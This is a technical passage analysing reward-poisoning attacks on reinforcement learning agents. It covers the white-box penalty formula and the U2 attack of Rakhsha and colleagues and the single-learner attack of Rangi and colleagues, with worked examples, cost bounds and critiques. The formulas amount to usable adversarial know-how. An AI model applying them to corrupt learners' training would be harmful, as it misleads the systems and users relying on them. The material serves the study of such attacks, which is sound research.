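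The first part, $Q-V$, is how much more the action is worth than the target action, including its effect on later rewards. The attacker has to cancel all of it. In the example, the target policy is worth $0.4/(1-0.5)=0.8$ from either state. Taking the better action once is worth $1+0.5\times0.8=1.4$, which is 0.6 more. This equals the difference between the two rewards because the action doesn't affect the next state.

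The second part, $\epsilon/\mu$, creates the margin. The neighbour takes the penalised action only when it is in state $s$, so each penalty has to lower its average score for all the steps until the next visit. Without discounting, $1/\mu$ is the average number of steps between visits. In the example it is 2, and a margin of 0.05 per step requires an extra penalty of 0.1. The total is

$$\Delta^*=0.6+\frac{0.05}{0.5}=0.7$$

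The better action now appears to give a reward of 0.3. A neighbouring policy that takes it in one of the two states scores $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.4=0.35$, exactly 0.05 below the target policy.

The second part can be the larger one when visits are rare. If the neighbour spent only 1% of its time in a state, the same margin would add 5 to the penalty there. The attack requires every policy to visit every state sometimes, because otherwise $\mu$ could be zero and no finite penalty would create the margin. A bandit has only one state, so $\mu=1$ and the formula reduces to the oracle attack with margin $\epsilon$.

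Each penalty appears in only one neighbour's condition, so the attacker can calculate each one separately. $\Delta^*$ therefore makes every penalty as small as possible, not only the largest. It would still be the solution if the attacker wanted to minimise the sum of the penalties or the sum of their squares.

Rakhsha and colleagues point out in the U2 paper that any penalty larger than $\Delta^*$ also works. Making a non-target action look even worse can't put it ahead of the target, and it doesn't affect the penalties needed elsewhere. A penalty that is too small can make the attack fail, as in bandits. An attacker who is unsure of the environment should therefore err toward a larger penalty by overestimating $Q$ and underestimating $V$ and $\mu$. This assumes that poisoned rewards can take any value. If they had to stay between 0 and 1, the penalty in the example could not exceed 1.

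### From penalties to attack cost

The attacker pays only when the learner deviates, so the cost depends on how many deviations there are. The 2020 paper gives a bound for learners that maximise their average reward without discounting. Under the poisoned rewards, each deviation loses the learner at least $\epsilon/\mu_{\max}$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target. A learner with limited regret can't afford many such losses:

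$$\mathbb{E}[\text{deviations}]\le\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon}\left(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]+2\max_s|V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)|\right)$$

In this setting, $V$ measures how much better it is to start in one state than another, so in the example it is zero. Each deviation earns 0.3 instead of 0.4, a loss of 0.1. A learner with regret of $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 over a million steps, can therefore deviate at most 10,000 times on average.

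Discounted rewards need a slightly different argument, which appears in the extended version of the paper, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*. Here the learner's guarantee limits how often it takes an action that no nearly optimal policy would take. If "nearly optimal" means within $\epsilon$ of the best score, every deviation counts as such an action, because all other policies are at least $\epsilon$ behind. (At exactly $\Delta^*$ some neighbours sit right on the boundary, so strictly the attacker needs a hair more.)

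The rest is simple. In the cost measure of the U2 paper, a deviation costs the attacker at most the largest penalty plus the fixed charge $\lambda$, and every other step is free. If each learner deviates at most $D$ times in $T$ steps, then

$$\text{Cost}\le\left(\max_{s,a}\Delta^*(s,a)+\lambda\right)\frac{D}{T}$$

The number of learners doesn't matter, since the cost is an average over all of them. With $\lambda=1$ and 10,000 deviations in a million steps, the bound in the example is

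$$(0.7+1)\times\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.017\text{ per step}$$

Changing rewards accounts for only 0.007 of this, a total of 7,000 over the million steps, and the charge for deviations accounts for the rest. Setting the penalty too high would raise the bound only slightly, to 0.02 for a penalty of 1 instead of 0.7, even if the learner deviated just as often.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attack on a chain of four states in which the target policy was always to move right. The learner used UCRL, a no-regret algorithm that the attacker knew nothing about. Averaged over 20 runs, both the share of steps on which the learner deviated from the target policy and the attack cost per step kept falling. When the attacker could also change the rewards of target actions, the total cost grew in proportion to time, as expected.

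The extended version repeated the experiment with attacks that changed transitions as well as rewards, and added a Q-learning agent that never stopped exploring. Against this agent, the attack cost per step fell at first and then levelled off. Because the agent keeps choosing random actions at a fixed rate, however bad they look, its regret grows linearly and the no-regret argument doesn't apply. The attack still worked, but its total cost kept growing.

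### A missing factor in the formula

The term $\epsilon/\mu$ is correct only if the score is an average per step, as defined above. The U2 paper instead defines the score as the total discounted reward, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large, while its $\mu$ still adds up to 1 over all states. With that combination, the identity for a neighbour becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\left(\rho^{\pi^\dagger}-\rho^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}}\right)=\mu^{\pi^\dagger_{s,a}}(s)\left(V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)-Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)\right)$$

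and the margin term should be $(1-\gamma)\epsilon/\mu$. The paper prints it without the factor $1-\gamma$.

The slip probably comes from mixing two conventions. The U2 paper cites *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) for the identity, but that paper uses total rewards with visit frequencies that don't add up to 1, so it needs no extra factor. *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) uses total rewards with normalised frequencies and includes the factor. The extended version of the 2020 paper uses the average score throughout, and the formula is correct as printed for that score. One of the proofs in the U2 paper also uses the average score, so the mistake is most likely in the paper's definition of the score, not in the formula.

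In the example, reading $\epsilon=0.05$ as a margin in total reward would reduce the required penalty from 0.7 to 0.65. Under that reading, the printed margin term would be 100 times larger than necessary at a discount factor of 0.99. The attack would still work with the larger penalty, but that penalty would no longer be the smallest possible.

### What "optimal" means here

The U2 paper calls this the optimal white-box attack. It is optimal for the program above because no smaller penalties would work once the attacker has fixed $\epsilon$ and decided to leave the rewards for target actions unchanged. It therefore also minimises the upper bound on the attack cost for a given number of deviations, but not necessarily the cost itself. The bound counts every deviation at the largest penalty, even if that penalty belongs to a state that the learner hardly ever visits.

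The choice of $\epsilon$ can matter more than the choice of penalties. Suppose the learner in the example has a regret of 1,000 regardless of the margin. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the penalty from 0.7 to 1 but cuts the maximum number of deviations from 10,000 to 2,500, so the bound falls from 0.017 to 0.005 per step. The same pattern appeared with UCB in the bandit setting.

The program also excludes attacks that alter transitions as well as rewards. Such attacks might succeed with much smaller changes, as the extended version found for a learner that plans with a poisoned model of the environment. The program cannot represent attacks that adapt to the learner's Q-table either, because its penalties depend only on the current state and action.

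## An unknown environment and many learners: the U2 attack

An attacker needs the true rewards and transition probabilities to calculate the closed-form penalty $\Delta^*$. U2, the attack that Rakhsha and colleagues designed, starts with neither. It learns both by using the first few learners to explore the environment instead of trying to mislead them.

So U2 needs many learners. $L$ of them train one after another in the same environment, each starting afresh and running for $T$ steps. Examples are autopilots that learn to drive on the same roads, or virtual assistants that each adapt to one user. The attack cost is averaged over all $LT$ steps and includes the usual penalty of $\lambda$ for each deviation. A high cost on the early learners can therefore still give a low average if enough others follow.

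### Coin flips as rewards

During the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin toss regardless of the state and action. The attacker sees the true reward before replacing it, and the learner still moves between states according to the true transition probabilities. Each step therefore adds one record of the real environment to the attacker's data.

Learners that train on genuine rewards give the attacker less useful data, because they soon stop taking inferior actions. In the two-state example, the attacker most needs to know the value of the target action, which gives a reward of 0.4 while the other action gives 1. A learner with a regret of 1,000 takes the target action at most about 1,700 times in a million steps.

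Coin flips solve this problem because a competent learner has to find out whether the coins are all fair. Every action gives the same reward on average, so the learner would lose nothing by settling on any action at once, but it doesn't know this.

A learner is "competent" if, in any environment, it finds a policy whose score is within $\alpha$ of the best after $T$ steps, with a probability of failure of at most $\beta$. This requirement covers two environments that differ only slightly from the one with fair coins. For any state $s$ and action $a$, let $g$ be the smallest share of time that any policy taking $a$ in $s$ spends in $s$. The coin for this pair lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\alpha/g$ in one altered environment and $\tfrac12-\alpha/g$ in the other, while all the other coins stay fair.

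With $\alpha=0.01$ and $g=0.5$, as in the two-state example, the altered coins land heads 52% and 48% of the time. With the 52% coin, a policy that takes $a$ in $s$ scores at least 0.51 and every other policy scores 0.5, so a competent learner must learn to take $a$ in $s$. With the 48% coin, it must learn to avoid $a$ in $s$.

Suppose that, with fair coins, the learner often finishes training after only a few visits to this pair. A few tosses look much the same at 48%, 50% and 52%, so the learner would often have the same history in all three environments and choose the same final policy. That policy is wrong at 48% if it takes $a$, and wrong at 52% if it avoids $a$. To keep its guarantee in both environments, the learner must toss the coin often enough to tell 48% from 52%.

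The proof makes this exact. Suppose the learner makes too few visits with probability at least $\delta$. Those runs divide into the ones whose final policy takes $a$ in $s$ and the ones whose final policy doesn't, so one group has a probability of at least $\delta/2$. Leaving out runs with a very unusual number of heads removes at most $\delta/4$. Each remaining run is at least $4\beta/\delta$ times as likely in the altered environment as with the fair coin. The learner therefore chooses wrongly there with probability at least

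$$\frac{\delta}{4}\times\frac{4\beta}{\delta}=\beta$$

which contradicts its guarantee. Working backwards from the likelihoods gives the number of visits to the pair that each learner must make, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$N(s,a)\ \ge\ \frac{g^2}{\alpha^2}\cdot\frac{0.02\left(\log\frac{\delta}{4\beta}\right)^2}{\log\frac{8}{\delta}+1.34\log\frac{\delta}{4\beta}}$$

Better learners have a smaller $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and lowering either raises this number. Halving $\alpha$ quadruples it, because detecting a coin's bias takes four times as many tosses when the bias is half as large. The most capable learners are therefore the most useful to the attacker, both when they explore the environment and later when they are attacked.

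The result is also useful outside security, in research on how a program can explore an environment before anyone has decided what task it will perform there. One earlier exploration algorithm, UCBZERO, amounted to running a particular no-regret learner on uninformative rewards. The paper that introduced it left open whether other no-regret learners would explore in the same way, and Rakhsha and colleagues showed that they all do.

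### One penalty for every plausible environment

After each exploring learner finishes, the attacker averages the genuine rewards for each pair and counts how often each next state followed. These give estimates $\hat R$ and $\hat P$. The attacker then keeps every environment $(\tilde R,\tilde P)$ that is consistent with the data:

$$|\tilde R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)|\le\frac{u}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},\qquad \sum_{s'}|\tilde P(s,a,s')-\hat P(s,a,s')|\le\frac{w}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

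Writing $S$ and $A$ for the numbers of states and actions, the widths are

$$u=\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{2SAL}{p}},\qquad w=\sqrt{2\log\frac{2SAL}{p}+2S\log2}$$

where $\sigma$ bounds the noise in the rewards and $p$ is a probability of failure that the attacker chooses. The widths make it unlikely that the true environment ever drops out of the set. They also contain $L$, so the attacker needs at least a rough upper limit on how many learners are coming.

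The attacker has to find a penalty that works in every environment in the set, since any of them might be the true one. As any penalty above $\Delta^*$ also makes the target policy optimal, the attacker can take the worst case for each ingredient of the formula:

$$\hat\Delta(s,a)=\left[\,Q_{\text{high}}(s,a)-V_{\text{low}}(s)+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}(s)}\,\right]^+$$

Here $Q_{\text{high}}$ is the highest plausible value of taking the non-target action once, $V_{\text{low}}$ is the lowest plausible value of the target policy, and $\mu_{\text{low}}$ is the smallest plausible share of time that the neighbouring policy spends in $s$. The penalty on target actions is still zero.

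To find $V_{\text{low}}$, the attacker starts from a value of zero in every state and repeatedly applies

$$v_{i+1}(s)=\min_r r+\gamma\min_d\sum_{s'}d(s')\,v_i(s')$$

where $r$ and $d$ range over the plausible rewards and next-state probabilities for the target action in $s$. This is ordinary policy evaluation with an adversary choosing the environment, and the values settle at $V_{\text{low}}$. Replacing each minimum with a maximum gives the highest plausible values, and one more step from those gives $Q_{\text{high}}$. For $\mu_{\text{low}}$ the attacker uses a small trick. If state $s$ pays 1 and every other state pays nothing, then $1-\gamma$ times the value of a policy is exactly the share of time it spends in $s$, so the same procedure finds the lowest plausible share. The whole calculation takes about one run of the procedure for each state and action.

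In the two-state example with $\sigma=1$, $p=0.05$ and a million learners, $u$ is about 6.1 and $w$ about 6.4. After 10,000 visits to each pair, the attacker knows each average reward to within about 0.06. If the estimates are exactly right, $V_{\text{low}}$ is 0.68 instead of 0.8, $Q_{\text{high}}$ is 1.52 instead of 1.4, and $\mu_{\text{low}}$ is 0.484 instead of 0.5. The penalty is then 0.95, compared with 0.7 for an attacker who knows the environment. The extra 0.25 adds little to the total change in rewards, since the learner will seldom take the penalised action.

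### When to stop exploring

If the attacker stops exploring too early, it has to use large penalties for all the remaining learners, but if it stops too late, it uses extra learners on coin flips for very little extra accuracy. U2 controls this tradeoff with a parameter $m$, the maximum amount by which any penalty may exceed $\Delta^*$.

The attacker can't check this directly without knowing $\Delta^*$, but can calculate a limit on how wrong the estimates might be. Exploration ends once, for every state and action,

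$$2\hat e_Q+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}(s)}-\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}(s)+e_\mu}\le m$$

with

$$\hat e_Q=\frac{2u+2\gamma\hat R_{\text{range}}w}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N_{\min}}},\qquad e_\mu=\frac{2\gamma w}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{N_{\min}}}$$

$N_{\min}$ is the number of visits to the least-visited pair, and $\hat R_{\text{range}}$ is the largest plausible difference between any two average rewards. The term $\hat e_Q$ bounds the error in both $Q_{\text{high}}$ and $V_{\text{low}}$, so it appears twice. The rest bounds the error in $\mu_{\text{low}}$.

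This rule uses only the attacker's own data and settings, so the attacker can wait until the condition holds without knowing $\alpha$ or $\beta$. However, the attacker can't tell beforehand how many learners exploration will use up.

The rule is also very conservative. After 10,000 visits to each pair in the example, the left-hand side is about 1.4, although the penalty is only 0.25 too high. With $m=0.1$, the attacker would have to continue until each pair had about 1.7 million visits.

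### The guarantee

The main theorem assumes that $\alpha<\mu_{\min}/(2\sqrt2)$ and $\beta<1/(8SA)$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. Both are demands on the learner. If some policy visits some state only 1% of the time, for example, the learner has to get within about 0.0035 of the best score. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-4p$,

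$$\text{Cost}(T,L)\le\frac{k_0}{L}\left(\max_{s,a}|R(s,a)|+\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{2k_0T}{p}}+1+\lambda\right)+\left(\max_{s,a}\Delta^*(s,a)+\lambda+m\right)\frac{D}{T}$$

where $k_0$ is an upper limit on the number of exploring learners and $D$ is the largest number of deviations that any later learner makes. The four $p$'s cover four things that could go wrong: the true environment might fall outside the attacker's set, exploration might use more than $k_0$ learners, the noise might be unusually large, or some learner might break its guarantee.

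The term with $k_0/L$ is the attack cost from exploration. The bracket is the most that one exploration step is likely to add to it: the largest average reward, plus the noise, plus 1 for the coin, plus the penalty for a deviation. Since $k_0$ grows only like $\log L$, this term goes to zero as the number of learners grows.

The rest is the cost of the attack phase. Its bound is the same as for an attacker who knows the environment, except that $m$ raises it by $m$ times the deviation rate $D/T$. If later learners deviate on 1% of steps and $m$ is 0.1, not knowing the environment adds only 0.001 per step to the bound once exploration is over. Rakhsha and colleagues say that, with suitable settings, the attack cost is "not much worse than the optimal white-box attack". They compare upper bounds, though, which doesn't show how the actual costs compare.

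### How many learners the theorem requires

The "suitable settings" matter a great deal. In the earlier two-state example, with $\gamma=0.5$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\lambda=1$, an attacker who knew the environment had a bound of 0.017 per step, assuming 10,000 deviations in a million steps. For U2, let $m=0.1$, $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.001$, $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.05$, with a million learners.

The theorem needs enough visits to every pair to make certain that the stopping rule is satisfied. That number, $N_0$, is the square of the largest of three quantities:

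$$\frac{2u}{R_{\text{range}}},\qquad \frac{8\,(u+2\gamma w R_{\text{range}})}{m\,(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \frac{2\gamma w\,(6\epsilon+m\mu_{\min})}{m\,(1-\gamma)\,\mu_{\min}^2}$$

where $R_{\text{range}}$ is the true spread of the average rewards, 0.6 in this case. Their squares come to about 420, 10.2 million and 32,000, so $N_0$ is 10.2 million.

The limit on exploring learners then follows from

$$k_0=8\log\frac1p+\frac{4N_0}{n}$$

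where $n$ is the number of visits that a competent learner is certain to contribute, from the coin-flip argument with $g=\mu_{\min}$ and $\delta=1/(2SA)$. The factor of 4 allows for learners that fall short. In the example $n$ is only about 68, which gives

$$k_0\approx24+\frac{4\times10{,}170{,}000}{67.5}\approx602{,}600$$

So the theorem allows for 60% of the million learners doing nothing but exploring. The bracket in the exploration term is about 10.9, which makes the term about 6.5 per step. The guarantee is useless at this size and with this choice of $m$, because an attacker who did nothing would incur a penalty of at most $\lambda=1$ per step, even if the learners never took a target action.

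Adding learners shrinks the exploration term, but it takes about 510 million of them to bring it down to 0.017, the informed attacker's whole bound. By then $k_0$ has risen to about 796,000, because the confidence widths grow with $\log L$. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 would make the requirement $N_0$ about a thousand times larger.

These constants are very loose upper bounds on what U2 needs. Faced with identical coins, a learner that spread its million steps evenly over the four pairs would visit each one 250,000 times, while the theorem relies on only 68. The attacker could also stop at about 1.7 million visits to each pair, as calculated above, instead of 10.2 million. At 250,000 visits per learner, it would need about seven learners instead of 602,600.

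The theorem also overestimates how much the attacker changes the reward at each exploration step. It allows almost 8 for noise at every step, but Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1$ has an average size of about 0.8. If the learner takes the two actions equally often, replacing a noisy reward with a coin flip changes it by a little under 1 on average, and deviations add another 0.5. With these figures, exploration would add no more than 0.017 to the average change per step once there were a few hundred learners. This is a rough estimate for an idealised learner in a tiny environment, and a real learner might divide its steps much less evenly. Still, the gap between a few hundred and 510 million is a good reason not to treat $k_0$ as a forecast.

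The choice of $m$ also has a large effect. With a million learners and everything else unchanged, the theorem gives:

| $m$ | Limit on exploring learners | Exploration, per step | Attack phase, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 602,600 | 6.5 | 0.018 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 6,050 | 0.062 | 0.027 | 0.089 |
| 2.5 | 990 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 84 | 0.0008 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Insisting on a penalty within 0.1 of the ideal is a bad bargain here. An attacker who tolerates a penalty that is 2.5 too high gets a bound of 0.052, about three times the informed attacker's. The extra penalty applies on only 1% of steps, while the number of exploring learners falls roughly with the square of $m$. (This assumes that the learner copes equally well with larger penalties. Regret bounds usually grow with the range of the rewards, so the true saving would be smaller.)

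An attacker can't draw up this table in advance, though, because $k_0$ depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\mu_{\min}$, which are unknown. Li and colleagues later made a related criticism of U2. They argued that it is hard to establish when to switch from exploring to attacking, and they called the method heuristic. That label seems unfair, since U2 has an explicit stopping rule and a proof. But the rule only moves the difficulty to the choice of $m$, and the theorem doesn't specify how to choose it. Rakhsha and colleagues themselves suggest that a more adaptive attack might do better. It would treat each learner as one round of a bandit problem and each possible reward function as an arm, so that the attacker gradually learns which poisoned rewards have the lowest attack cost.

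Experiments would help settle how many learners U2 really uses, but there don't seem to be any. The paper contains only theory, and the abstract for Rakhsha and colleagues' 2021 NeurIPS workshop talk mentions no experiments. The workshop was non-archival (NeurIPS, *Call for Papers*, 2021), so it produced no proceedings with a fuller version, and Rakhsha's list of publications gives only the workshop paper. *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*, the dissertation of co-author Zhang (2021), reports experiments on several other attacks but has no chapter on U2.

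U2 is unusual among black-box attacks because it has a full proof but no experimental data. It estimates the environment and then attacks it, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the standard black-box approach. They describe the guarantees for attacks of this kind, including their own, as "primarily empirical".

### The term that grows with T

Rangi and colleagues object to U2's total cost. They calculate that exploration adds a term of order $T\log L$, which is linear in $T$. They also note that U2 can't work when $L$ is small. Their own black-box attack on a single learner avoids the linear term.

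The problem comes partly from U2's need to estimate the transition probabilities as well as the rewards, which is the cause they give, but at least as much from the design of the exploration phase. U2 replaces every reward of an exploring learner, including the rewards for target actions, and it checks the stopping rule only between learners. Even if the first thousand steps provided all the data it needed, the attacker would keep replacing rewards with coin flips until the learner had finished its $T$ steps. At least one learner always has all its rewards replaced this way, so the total cost can't grow more slowly than $T$.

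U2 works with whole learners because the theory relies on a no-regret guarantee, which applies only when a learner faces one fixed set of rewards from start to finish. If a learner trained on coin flips and then received penalties, its rewards would change partway through.

A defense of U2 is that the linear term disappears from the average per step as the number of learners grows. Both this defense and the objection are correct. It is still unclear how many learners are needed before exploration no longer accounts for most of the total.

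Let each exploration step cost $c_E$, and let each deviation in the attack phase cost $c_A$, including the charge $\lambda$. If each later learner deviates $b\sqrt T$ times for some constant $b$, the two phases cost about

$$c_E\,k_0\,T\quad\text{and}\quad c_A\,b\sqrt T\,L$$

in total. They are equal when

$$L=\frac{c_E}{b\,c_A}\,k_0\sqrt T$$

So the break-even number of learners is roughly a constant times $k_0\sqrt T$. In the example, $c_E$ is 10.9, $c_A$ is 1.7 and $b$ is 10, so the constant is 0.64. With $k_0$ at 796,000 and $T$ at a million, this gives 510 million learners, as before.

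Well above the break-even number, exploration is a small part of the attack cost, and U2's bound is close to the informed attacker's. Below it, exploration accounts for most of the cost, and reducing $m$ makes the bound worse.

With a fixed number of learners, longer training can also widen the knowledge gap, measured as a ratio. Suppose 510 million learners train for 100 million steps each instead of one million, with $k_0$ unchanged. The informed attacker's bound falls to a tenth, about 0.0017 per step, because learners deviate on a smaller share of steps. The part of U2's bound that comes from exploration hardly changes per step, since it depends on how many learners the attacker gives up and not on how long they train. U2's bound is then more than ten times the informed attacker's, although the difference between them is still about 0.018 per step.

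In practice $k_0$ would probably fall as training gets longer, because a learner that trains longer usually finds a better policy, which makes $\alpha$ smaller, and gives the attacker more data. For a learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$, $\alpha$ would typically shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, and $k_0$ would fall roughly like $1/T$. The break-even number would also fall at first. But $k_0$ can't drop below $8\log(1/p)$, which is 24 learners at $p=0.05$, and once $k_0$ nears this minimum, the break-even number rises with $\sqrt T$ again.

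Data from before the attack would remove the linear term. Rakhsha and colleagues consider an attacker who has already watched other learners in the same environment and goes straight to the attack phase. With 10,000 records of each state-action pair in the example, their bound is about 0.030 per step, compared with 0.017 for full knowledge. But the records have to include every action in every state, and ordinary learners provide few records of actions they have learned to avoid.

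Whether there are enough learners depends on the system. A company that trains a separate assistant for each user might conceivably have hundreds of millions of learners. The paper's own example of a shopping site fits less well. If the site runs a single ranking algorithm that learns continuously, then $L=1$, and U2 spends that learner's entire training flipping coins and has no learner left to attack.

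## A single learner: penalise more instead of learning more

When there is only one learner, the attacker has to start misleading it while still knowing almost nothing about the environment. Rangi and colleagues designed a black-box attack for this case. Their attacker estimates average rewards as it goes but never estimates the transition probabilities. Instead, it makes each non-target action look so bad that no later rewards could make up for it.

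The learner trains for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, without discounting. The attacker initially knows the noise level $\sigma$ and a number $M$ such that every average reward lies between $-M$ and $M$. Poisoned rewards can take any value.

### A penalty for the worst possible future

For each state and action, the attacker keeps the average of the genuine rewards and an interval around it. After $N$ visits the interval extends on each side by

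$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{4\log(2THSA)}{N}}$$

Before the first visit it runs from $-M$ to $M$. Let $\text{low}(s,a)$ and $\text{high}(s,a)$ be its two ends. The attacker leaves the reward alone when the learner takes the target action. If the learner takes any other action at step $h$, the attacker replaces its reward with

$$r'=\text{low}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))-\epsilon-(H-h)\left(\max_{x,b}\,\text{high}(x,b)-\min_{x,b}\,\text{low}(x,b)\right)$$

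where $x$ and $b$ range over all states and actions. The first term is a cautious estimate of what the target action would have earned, and $\epsilon$ is a margin. At the last step of an episode these two are enough. Earlier on, $H-h$ steps remain, and the non-target action might lead to the highest possible reward at each of them while the target action leads to the lowest. The last term cancels that advantage in full.

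Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's loss from a single deviation. In the 2020 benchmark, $\epsilon$ was a margin between the average scores of two policies, so that formula divides by $\mu$ and this one doesn't.

For comparison, Rangi and colleagues give a white-box attack on episodic learning. An attacker who knows the transitions can calculate the expected rewards after each action and cancel only the real difference between them.

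The two-state environment from the earlier sections shows how much larger the black-box penalty is. The target action earns 0.4, the other action earns 1, and neither affects the next state. Let episodes have three steps, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $M=1$. An attacker who knows all this sets the non-target reward to 0.3 at every step, a penalty of 0.7. An attacker who knows the averages exactly but not the transitions has to set it at the first step to

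$$0.4-0.1-2\,(1-0.4)=-0.9$$

which is a penalty of 1.9. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a million episodes, the penalties are:

| Step | Environment known | Only averages known | 100 visits to each pair | No data, only $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

(The fourth column assumes that the estimates are exactly right.)

The formula penalises more than it needs to. Its maximum and minimum cover every action. The learner soon stops taking some of these actions, so their intervals stay wide. The proof compares deviating once and then returning to the target policy with never deviating. After the deviation only target actions matter, so the maximum and minimum need to cover only those. In the example all target actions earn 0.4, and with accurate estimates the penalty would fall to about 0.7 at every step, even though the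 attacker still knew nothing about the transitions.

### Why the total stays near $\sqrt T$

The theorem is for learners whose regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt T\,H^{\alpha})$ for some constant $\alpha\ge1$. As with the benchmark attack, the learner's regret limits its deviations, here to the regret divided by $\epsilon$. Multiplying by the largest change that the attacker might make on one step gives a total attack cost of

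$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\sqrt T\,H^{\alpha+1}\left(\epsilon+\sqrt{\log(HTSA)}\right)}{\epsilon}\right)$$

This holds for large enough $T$, with probability at least $1-\delta-2/(HSAT)$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the learner misses its regret bound.

An attacker that doesn't know the environment has to penalise each deviation from the target actions more heavily, but it doesn't have to alter rewards on any additional steps. It needs no exploration phase, because it sees the rewards of target actions without altering them and learns about other actions whenever the learner deviates.

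Suppose the learner in the example has a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes. It then deviates at most 10,000 times in three million steps. The informed attacker changes the rewards by at most about 7,000 in total, and an attacker who knows only $M$ changes them by at most about 61,000. Replacing every reward with a coin flip, as U2 does while it explores, would change the rewards by about 1.5 million in total and wouldn't mislead the learner.

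Rangi and colleagues point out that an attacker could also use their method on $L$ learners one after another, for a total of $\tilde O(L\sqrt T)$. This total does not have the $T\log L$ term that U2's has, but the settings differ because U2's learners discount their rewards.

### A factor or an added term?

Rangi and colleagues describe the excess over their white-box attack in two ways, once as an additional factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ and once as an additional cost of that order. Over a long run these are very different claims. The proofs in their appendix show which one is right. With $D=\sqrt T\,H^{\alpha}/\epsilon$ for the order of the number of deviations, the two upper bounds are of order

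$$D\,(HM+\epsilon)\quad\text{and}\quad D\left(HM+\epsilon+H\sigma\sqrt{\log(HTSA)}\right)$$

leaving out other logarithmic factors. The extra term is an addition to each poisoned reward, and the attacker pays it on every deviation. For the total attack cost it is therefore a factor, and the difference between the two bounds grows like $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The factor itself barely grows. In the example $\sqrt{\log(HTSA)}$ is about 4.0 for a million episodes and 5.5 for a trillion.

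Both bounds contain $H^{\alpha+1}$, with $H^{\alpha}$ coming from the learner's regret and another $H$ from the size of the penalties. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) proves regret bounds for two versions of Q-learning, with $\alpha=2.5$ and $\alpha=2$ when $T$ counts episodes. The best possible value is 1.5, which the algorithm in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) achieves. Doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the bound on the attack cost by between 5.7 and 11.3 for these learners.

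Both bounds contain the same power of $H$, so longer episodes don't seem to widen the knowledge gap, but the actual penalties can behave differently. In the example, the informed attacker's penalty is 0.7 however long the episodes are. An attacker who knows the averages and uses the formula as printed applies a first-step penalty of $0.7+0.6(H-1)$, or 60.1 for episodes of 100 steps. The informed attacker needs a penalty that large only if a non-target action really leads to much higher rewards later.

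### Learning nothing at all

The attacker could avoid the $\sqrt{\log T}$. After a single visit to a state-action pair, the attacker replaces the interval from $-M$ to $M$ with the confidence interval, even if the new one is wider. With $\sigma=1$ and a million episodes, the new interval extends 8.2 on each side of the estimate. If every pair in the example has had one visit and the estimates happen to be right, the penalty at the first step is about 43, compared with 6.1 when there is no data. An attacker who always kept the narrower interval would never need a penalty above 6.1, and the penalty would no longer depend on $T$.

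The attacker could skip the estimates. The penalties in the last column of the table use only $M$ and work from the first episode to the last. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, similarly observe that when genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who can use any number succeeds by setting every non-target reward to $-H$. A learner who deviates at step $h$ and then returns to the target policy gets at most $-H+(H-h)=-h$ from that step on, while a learner who never deviates gets at least 0. They add that such an attack is easy to detect because $-H$ is far outside the normal range.

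A fixed penalty also does surprisingly well in the discounted example from the U2 section, where any penalty above the $\Delta^*$ of Rakhsha and colleagues works. If all average rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.5$, no action can be worth more than $2/(1-\gamma)=4$ above the target action, so a penalty of 4.1 makes every deviation lose at least 0.1 in any such environment. With 10,000 deviations in a million steps and $\lambda=1$, the bound is

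$$(4.1+1)\times\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.051\text{ per step}$$

The lowest bound for U2 in the earlier table was 0.052, which took a million learners and a well-chosen $m$. The fixed penalty needs one learner and no exploration but, unlike U2, it needs a range that is sure to contain every average reward.

These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that a harsher penalty doesn't cause more deviations. Jin and colleagues' guarantee, for example, applies to rewards between 0 and 1. A learner built for a wider range normally has a proportionally larger regret bound, so a heavy penalty could increase both the number of deviations and the size of the reward change at each one.

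The theorem of Rangi and colleagues has the same weakness. It assumes a regret bound "in the absence of attack", but the proof applies that bound to the poisoned rewards, which fall outside the usual range and drift as the attacker's estimates change. A fixed penalty at least avoids the drift, so the argument for that cruder attack is stronger.

### When both attackers fail

With bounded rewards, over-penalising has a limit. Rangi and colleagues prove this with an environment of two states and two actions. One action stays in the current state and the other switches to the other state. The average rewards are:

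| State | Stay (target action) | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 |

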